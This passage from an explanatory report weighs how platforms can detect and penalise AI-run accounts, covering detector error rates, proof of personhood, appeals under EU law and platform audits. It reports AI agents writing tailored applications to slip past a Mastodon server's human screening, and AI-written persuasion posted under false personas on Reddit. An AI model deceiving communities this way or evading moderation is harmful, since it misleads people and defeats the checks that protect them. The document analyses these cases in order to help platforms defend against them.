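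Outsiders can hardly check how often these signals are wrong, because only the platform has the device and network records. Anyone can run a text classifier on essays from 2015, however, so almost all published error rates are for text.

### What a flag is worth

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low. Whether it is low enough depends on how many AI-run accounts there are to find, as a hypothetical network with 100 million accounts shows. Suppose its detector catches 95% of AI-run accounts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 2% of accounts are AI-run, the detector correctly flags 1.9 million of the 2 million. It also flags 1% of the 98 million people, or 980,000. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are AI-run:

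1,900,000 ÷ (1,900,000 + 980,000) ≈ 66%

If only 0.1% of accounts are AI-run, about ten of every eleven accounts that the same detector flags are run by humans. The last two rows of the table use Pangram's false positive rate on scientific abstracts.

| AI-run accounts | False positive rate | Correctly flagged | People wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1,900,000 | 980,000 | 66% |
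| 0.1% | 1% | 95,000 | 999,000 | about 9% |
| 2% | 0.02% | 1,900,000 | 19,600 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 95,000 | 19,980 | 83% |

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Pangram calculated a competitor's false positive rate at 9.24%. It noted that most documents flagged at such a rate would be written by humans, since people write most documents.

The better figures are less certain than they look. With one error in 5,000 abstracts, Nakajima and Mizuno's confidence interval allows a false positive rate as high as 0.11%, which would lower precision in the last row from 83% to 46%. Precision would fall to about 50% if the false positive rate stayed at 0.02% but the detector caught only a fifth of the AI-run accounts, the share of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites that Pangram caught.

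Errors also accumulate when an operator checks every post. If a classifier wrongly flags one human post in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a person who writes 1,000 posts has a 63% chance of at least one false flag:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A platform that suspended accounts after a single flag would eventually suspend most of its busiest human members.

An operator can estimate how common AI-run accounts are without knowing which ones they are. If the detector flags 2.88% of all accounts, a simple correction recovers the true share:

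(flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate) = (2.88% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%) = 2%

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of this idea to more than five million webpages, with error rates that varied by language, type of site and length. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, so even a detector with constant error rates would be more precise on the least connected sites. These figures are for pages and don't apply to calculations about accounts.

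The right penalty depends on precision because each penalty does a different amount of harm to the people it hits by mistake. An operator should act on a flag only if

precision × benefit of acting correctly > (1 − precision) × harm of acting wrongly

If wrongly suspending a person does nine times as much harm as suspending an AI-run account does good, the operator should suspend flagged accounts only when precision is above 90%. If wrongly asking a person to confirm that they are human does a quarter as much harm as a correct request does good, precision above 20% is enough to justify asking. At 66% precision, this operator should ask flagged accounts to confirm but should not suspend them. At 9%, it should do neither. These weights are invented, and an operator may disagree with them, but to choose its own it must decide how many innocent people it will suspend to remove one machine.

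Further evidence can make a stronger penalty fair. If the operator in the 0.1% case retested everyone the first test flagged, using a fully independent test with the same error rates, and acted only when both tests agreed, precision would rise from 9% to about 90%. Two text classifiers are seldom that independent. Visokay and colleagues did not count Pangram's commercial detector as a separate measurement because its errors were too closely correlated with those of Pangram's open model. Combining a text score with a network signal would be better, since a person who writes stiffly is not especially likely to share a network address with 400 other accounts.

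### Applications to a small server

Kyle Kingsbury helps run a Mastodon server for about 600 queer people in the leather community. Newcomers have to write a sentence or two about their connection to it. For almost six years this kept out nearly all spam, because a spammer would have had to read the question and answer it sensibly.

In 2025 the server received an application that mentioned consent, specific interests and a wish to meet people who shared them. Kingsbury thought it sounded slightly machine-written, but some real applicants write like that, so he approved it. A few hours later the account posted an advertisement for a report on graphene batteries. Other servers had received similar applications, each tailored to the server's theme. In one, sent to a server with seven users, the applicant claimed to enjoy experimental art and "weird, bold, and expressive online creativity". Kingsbury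 strongly suspected that a market research company or its contractor was using a language model to study each server and write a suitable application.

The campaign was careless in other ways. The accounts used the same name and linked to the same website, so administrators who compared notes soon recognised them. They also connected from internet addresses in India, where the server has few members. Kingsbury could have blocked the whole country, but he would also have turned away any genuine applicant there. He expected later campaigns to correct these mistakes and to build believable personalities before advertising anything.

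He wrote that a wrong refusal "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community". Suppose 30 people and 10 programs apply in a month, and a moderator recognises seven of the programs but mistakes three of the people for machines. The moderator turns away ten applicants, three of them human, despite doing better than the admissions officers did with whole essays. Some of those three may know nobody like themselves where they live.

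A small server can reduce the harm of a mistake by postponing the decision. It could admit doubtful applicants but hold posts that contain links until a moderator has seen them. That would have stopped the battery advertisement without shutting anyone out, but volunteers would have to check the posts, and a program could post harmlessly for months first. Kingsbury thought forums like his might become untenable within five or ten years, and he was putting more effort into meeting people in person.

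### Proof of personhood

If an operator can't recognise machines, it can ask users to prove they are human. For years websites did this with CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as picking out the traffic lights in a photograph. But *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* cites a 2024 study that found no observable difference between people and AI in solving them. The remaining methods rely on things that are harder to copy.

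| Method | What the person provides | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Government identity | A passport, identity card or official digital identity | People without documents, or who fear their government |
| Biometric scheme | A body measurement, such as an iris scan | People whom the scanner can't read, who live far from one, or who refuse |
| Vouching | An invitation or endorsement from existing members | People who know nobody inside |

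World ID is the best-known biometric scheme. A device photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code, which the system compares with earlier codes to check that the person hasn't enrolled before. The person then keeps a credential on their phone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company behind World ID, so he has an interest in both the problem and a proposed solution.

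Any trusted issuer, including a government, could offer personhood credentials. The issuer checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. When that person later joins a website, their phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. In a well-designed scheme, the website also receives a code that is always the same for that person on that site but different on every other site. The site can use the code to stop one person from opening hundreds of accounts, but two sites can't track someone by comparing codes. A site could also use the code to cap each person's total number of posts.

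### Anonymity and exclusion

These credentials answer part of the anonymity objection, since the website never learns a name. A tenant could criticise her landlord under a pseudonym and still prove that she is a person. The protection is much weaker if the site asks for a photograph of her passport, because a leak or a court order could connect her name to her posts.

Even the better design creates a list of credential holders and gives an issuer the power to refuse or cancel credentials. If the issuer is a government, its critics may have to ask it for permission to speak online. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* also warns of function creep, in which a system built for a harmless purpose acquires a worse one. A check meant to stop spam could later become a condition for reading the news. The paper argues that consent is not valid when people have no real way to opt out. Anyone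 whose friends, employer and local council all use platforms that demand the same credential would be in that position. Biometrics add a permanent risk, because someone whose iris scan is stolen cannot change it like a password.

Limiting each person to one credential also makes wrongful bans harder to escape. Today, someone whom a platform wrongly bans can often open another account, but if the platform recognises the same person every time, the ban lasts until someone overturns it.

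People without documents may lose access even if they have done nothing suspicious. Suppose 3% of the hypothetical network's 100 million account holders cannot produce the document it demands. The network would shut out 3 million people to stop 2 million AI-run accounts. Accepting several kinds of proof would reduce this number, and so would asking only suspect accounts for proof, as Reddit does. An operator could also let unverified accounts post a few times a day and require proof only for more. People without documents could still post, while anyone trying to flood the site would need a credential for each small allowance.

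Vouching needs no documents or central database. Kingsbury considered requiring newcomers to meet a moderator in person, but saw that this would exclude people who are closeted, live under repression or are far from anyone else in the community. Vouching also gives existing members power over who may join. A membership fee avoids that problem and requires no identity information beyond what the payment reveals. The Mastodon server CoSocial charges $50 a year, and one of the people involved thinks no existing spam business could survive that fee, but many honest people can't afford it either.

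### Rented credentials and borrowed words

A credential proves that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is using it now. People can sell their credentials, lend them to relatives or have them stolen. If renting a credential cost $13, the median pay for account fraud on RentAHuman, a campaign could rent 1,000 for $13,000. A spammer who earns a few cents from each account would lose money at that price, but a government running an influence operation could easily afford it.

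The price of a credential still matters, because when a platform doesn't require one, the thousandth account costs almost nothing. An issuer could raise that price further by making credentials expire, or by tying them to a phone that the holder has to unlock with a face or fingerprint. Both measures also burden honest users, particularly those who share a phone with their family or can't afford a recent one.

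No credential can show who wrote a post. A verified person can copy a chatbot's answer into a post, or hand the account to an agent after passing the check. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* describes hybrid accounts, which a person operates at some times and a program at others, so a truthful answer about who operates an account may be wrong a day later. The paper therefore recommends combining checks that a person is present with other evidence, such as patterns of activity over time.

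A rule of one account per person would have limited the Zurich team, which used 34 accounts on r/changemyview, to one account for each person willing to lend their credentials. Each of those people could still have proved they were human, pasted in a model's argument and claimed to be a trauma counsellor.

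## Enforcing the rule, hearing appeals and checking results

Every method of finding machines makes mistakes, so an operator that restricts AI-generated posts or AI-run accounts also needs a way to correct them. Suppose a network's detector flags the tenants' group three days before a council hearing, because 40 members have pasted the same paragraph about it. A fair procedure would go roughly like this:

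1. The operator matches the penalty to its confidence, for example by asking the group to confirm that people run the accounts before it suspends any of them.
2. It notifies the group immediately, by a route that works even if the members can't log in.
3. It states the reason, including the rule, the posts or behaviour that triggered it, and whether software made the decision. The members can answer "40 accounts posted identical text", but they can't do much with "inauthentic behaviour".
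4. It lets the group appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.
5. It either confirms the penalty or restores the accounts, along with their reach, any income it withheld and their clean record.
6. It records the flag, the detector's version, the penalty, the result of the appeal and the time each step took.

Appeals about urgent posts, such as the tenants', should be heard first. Permanent steps, such as deleting an account's data, should wait until the appeal deadline has passed.

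### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires much of this procedure in the EU. Under Article 17, a platform must give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their posts, withholds payments or suspends their accounts for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must cover the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. A network that demotes an EU user's post for breaking its rule on AI-generated text must therefore tell the user why.

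The article makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a network doesn't have to give an explanation to a spammer selling reports on graphene batteries. A political bot isn't commercial, so its owner will usually be entitled to an explanation. That explanation can help the owner evade detection next time, but the Act only requires it to be as precise as is reasonably possible. An operator could say that an account posted at suspiciously regular intervals without revealing the threshold it uses.

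Article 20 gives users at least six months to appeal, free of charge. The text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* requires platforms to reverse wrong decisions without undue delay. Software may sort appeals and suggest answers, but qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which platforms may not make "solely on the basis of automated means".

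Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the company, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt from the duties on appeals, but they still have to give reasons for their decisions.

### A hypothetical appeal load

Human review becomes expensive when a detector covers a whole network. The hypothetical network with 100 million accounts wrongly flagged 980,000 people. If 20% of them appeal, and a reviewer can decide 100 cases a day, the work comes to:

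980,000 × 20% = 196,000 appeals

196,000 ÷ 100 = 1,960 reviewer-days

A team of 50 would need about eight working weeks, with less than five minutes for each case.

Spammers can appeal too. If they also appealed for 20% of the 1.9 million correctly flagged accounts, they would add 380,000 cases and raise the total to 5,760 reviewer-days. An AI agent can write an appeal as easily as a post, so the real figure could be much higher.

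The operator can save more work by flagging fewer people than by rushing its reviewers. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the appeals from genuine users to 19,600, or 196 reviewer-days, although the stricter threshold would probably miss more AI-run accounts. Asking flagged users for confirmation first would also help, because most people could settle the matter without a reviewer.

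In this example, 784,000 of the people wrongly flagged never appeal. Some won't have seen the notice, and others will assume nobody would read their appeal. So if an appeal reveals a fault in the detector, the operator should restore every account the fault affected, including those whose holders never appealed.

### Meta's mistaken bans

In July 2026 the New York Times reported on people who had wrongly lost their Facebook and Instagram accounts, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several of the cases. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta accused them of fraud and deception in March. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her that it would permanently delete her information. It added, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

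Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and she then lost the accounts because of alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the Times intervened.

Mistaken enforcement of a rule on AI could leave people in the same position as these two women, though neither was banned for using AI. Meta had announced in March that it would rely more on AI to judge accounts and handle appeals, and it later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work. More than 60,000 users signed a petition for explanations and human review. If software alone rejected Hanson's appeal, as Constantin's account suggests, the refusal probably breached Article 20. The Act also lets people in the EU take their case to an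 outside body, regardless of what Meta's message said.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, answered that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts that the Times asked about. The cases are therefore poor evidence against the new system, but they show how hard it was to get a mistake corrected.

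The 13% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions Meta makes. If its error rate per decision fell by 13% while it made 20% more decisions, the number of mistakes would rise slightly:

0.87 × 1.20 ≈ 1.04

The figure also doesn't distinguish between innocent people Meta banned and offenders it missed. A petition can't establish the error rate either, because people with no complaint have no reason to sign. An outside team could estimate it by re-examining a random sample of bans.

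### What the Oversight Board ordered

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation, has ruled on several fake or altered videos. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its broader recommendations don't.

In November 2025, Meta's Oversight Board considered protest footage that someone had paired with chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. Fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false when a user appealed against Meta's decision to leave this one up, according to Dataconomy's *Oversight Board permits manipulated Duterte video on Facebook* (2025). The Board agreed that the video could stay up but said it needed a "High-Risk" label. It also recommended a separate fact-checking queue for posts that resemble ones already checked, as Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content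 on Facebook* reports. Engadget found it hard to see why such a misleading video should stay up. The Board reasoned that a label interferes less with expression than removal does, and it reserves removal for falsehoods likely to contribute to imminent physical harm.

The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes a more complete failure. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa with the words "Live now". The video got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's systems never prioritized it for human review. A classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers the same day, but they never reviewed it.

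Meta had three labels that might have applied. It adds "AI Info" automatically to still images but not to videos, which get this label only if the person posting them says they used AI. The stronger "High Risk" and "High Risk AI" labels require a decision by Meta's internal policy team, which didn't look at the video until the Board chose the case in November. The team thought it was too late by then for a label to matter.

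The Board also asked who was behind the page. Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts for deception and spam, which also removed the page and the video. Until then the page had been eligible to earn money from viewers. Meta could have acted on the deception and spam in June without deciding whether the picture of Haifa was real.

On 10 March 2026, almost nine months after the post, the Board ruled that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label. Meta said it would label the content, according to DIGIT, though the original was already gone. The label could still help with copies, since the Board had found several unlabelled versions on Meta's platforms weeks later. Some members also wanted Meta to demote such videos during wars, because its labels don't reduce a post's reach unless a warning discourages people from sharing it.

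The Board recommended a separate set of rules for AI-generated content, much more frequent use of the high-risk labels and a public explanation of the penalties for failing to disclose AI. Meta had told the Board that it penalises only repeated failures, and only after escalation, but it hadn't stated this in its public rules. The Board also had to repeat the request it made in the Duterte case for a full public description of the labels.

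Removing a post doesn't necessarily stop the person who posted it. In *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, Čejková describes a fake news report on Facebook in which a Czech cardiologist promoted a miracle cure, supposedly just before he was murdered. Fact-checkers flagged the video and Meta eventually removed it, but the profile that posted it was later active again and spreading other manipulated material.

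### Buying fake engagement

Outsiders can test enforcement without a platform's help by breaking its rules on a small scale and watching what happens. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has done this since 2019. In the latest round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) put 126 non-political posts on seven platforms between September and November 2025 and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers. They traced the activity to 30,011 fake accounts and checked how much of it remained online.

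| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks | Price of a fake account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 71.5 |
| X | 82% | 43% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 6.7 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | 11.6 |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 8.6 |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 0.8 |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) | 7.2 |

On average, platforms removed about 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. This is an improvement, but the table also shows why counting removed accounts can mislead. The Russian network VKontakte removed nearly all of the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of their engagement. Posts on both sites would therefore still have looked falsely popular to readers.

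An operator should track the price of fake engagement as well as the price of a fake account. A fake X account cost little more than a cent, which suggests weak defences. But a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers cost more on X than on any other platform, perhaps because sellers there have to keep replacing accounts.

User reports achieved little. Five days after Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the surviving accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of the reported accounts, and X had removed 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake activity from posts that the researchers showed it directly but left similar activity on the other posts. It was also the only company that agreed to discuss the findings.

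The experiment measures crude commercial manipulation better than it measures persuasive AI agents. The team did build an automated system that wrote posts, made pictures and videos, and published them on all the platforms without further human help. But most of the accounts that supplied the purchased engagement were ordinary spam bots, and an operator could remove all of them and still miss agents that hold believable conversations.

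### Testing labels and planting bots

The publication Indicator twice tested how well platforms label AI-generated material by posting some itself. In October 2025, five platforms correctly labelled 169 of its 516 posts, about a third. For the second test, reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* in March 2026, Alexios Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what he posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

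IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry's technical standards body, explains that the failures arose because companies record AI use in different ways. Meta puts a simple tag in the file, while Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA standard. Instagram seemed to read the tag but not C2PA, and LinkedIn the reverse. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's version of C2PA. Companies could fix much of this by writing and reading both kinds of record.

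These percentages probably overstate how well the platforms label deceptive content, because Indicator used well-known tools and didn't try to hide the marks. The test also couldn't measure how often platforms wrongly label real photographs as AI-generated. An auditor could measure this by posting 200 ordinary photographs alongside the AI-generated ones.

In an older test at the University of Notre Dame, described in *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) created accounts by hand on eight platforms, then used a program that controlled a web browser to post AI-generated material. When they stopped checking at the end of July 2024, every platform still had at least one of the bots and its post up. Facebook and Instagram each suspended the team's first three accounts but not the fourth.

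The paper's conclusion that all eight platforms failed to detect the bots is therefore too broad. Most of the posts also consisted of the word "test", which no classifier could identify as machine-written, and the bots never contacted anyone. On Reddit, the bot posted in a forum the researchers had created and broke no rule. The experiment shows that software could post through a browser without an official API, a weakness X was still struggling with two years later. It doesn't measure how well X and Reddit enforce the rules they introduced in 2026.

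### Measures that mislead and measures that help

Companies often publish how many accounts they have removed or posts they have labelled. These figures, such as X's count of removals in July, can rise because enforcement improved, spam increased or the detector flagged more innocent people.

To be useful, a measure of results must show what share of the relevant cases was covered. Indicator reported in September 2026 that crowdsourced fact-checks on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Counting the fact-checks written would not have revealed how many false posts were missed.

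| Measure | How to obtain it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Investigate a random sample of all active accounts | Removals rise while prevalence stays the same |
| Share of views | Sample views instead of accounts | AI-run accounts become rarer but reach as many people |
| Wrongful penalties | Re-examine a random sample of penalties, including those nobody appealed | Mistakes fall mainly on one language or viewpoint |
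| Time to detection | Record the delay before action, and the views during it | Most views come before the operator acts |
| Price of fake accounts and engagement | Buy small amounts regularly | Prices stay flat or fall after a new rule |
| Displacement | Look for the same campaigns on other channels | Posts decline while uninvited messages increase |

To estimate prevalence, the operator could examine 10,000 randomly chosen accounts. If 200 are AI-run, the estimate is 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. Investigators will sometimes be wrong, but they can spend half an hour on each account and combine several kinds of evidence, which they couldn't do for all 100 million accounts. If the network removed one million AI-run accounts last year and two million this year, and the estimate was 2% both times, the people running them are replacing accounts as fast as the network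 removes them. The extra removals may still have kept the problem from growing, so the operator also needs to know whether more AI-run accounts are being created.

The share of accounts that are bots may not reflect how often users encounter AI-written content. An operator might remove 1.9 million dormant bots but leave 100,000 that post most of the AI-written replies people see. Sampling the content users view would reveal this.

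The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of wrongful penalties. If reviewers restored all 196,000 people who appealed in the hypothetical network, the operator could report that it had reversed only 6.8% of its 2.88 million flags, even though 34% were mistaken. An operator could lower the published figure by making it harder to appeal, which would treat people worse. The Digital Services Act asks larger services to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Re-examining a random sample of penalties would measure errors much better than counting reversals.

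The same sample can test for bias. If accounts that post in Tagalog receive more penalties than accounts that post in English, the reason may be that there is more spam in Tagalog. But if reviewers find that 8% of the Tagalog penalties were wrong and only 2% of the English ones were, the detector or the staff are treating Tagalog speakers unfairly. When checking for bias against political viewpoints, reviewers could judge the evidence of automation without seeing the text of the posts, so that their own opinions have less influence.

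Records of how long detection took should also include who noticed the violation, because if journalists keep finding the worst cases, the operator's own monitoring is missing them. YouTube banned six channels with fake AI-generated legal stories and stopped paying four others in response to reporting by Indicator in February 2026.

Displacement is the hardest to measure because no operator can see every channel. When a network stops an agent from replying to strangers, it can check whether linked accounts begin sending private messages, but it can't see the agent's emails. It could ask users who recently received unwanted replies whether the same sender has reached them elsewhere, or exchange information with mail providers about the web addresses a campaign promotes. Sharing details about particular people would create privacy risks, so the companies should do so only for confirmed campaigns.

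Even a fall in prevalence doesn't prove that the rule caused it, because spammers might have run out of money or an election might have ended. An operator can test the rule by introducing it in a random half of its communities and comparing the halves for two months before extending it to the rest. Spammers might distort the comparison by moving from one half to the other, but a sudden rise in the half without the rule would show that they had moved there.
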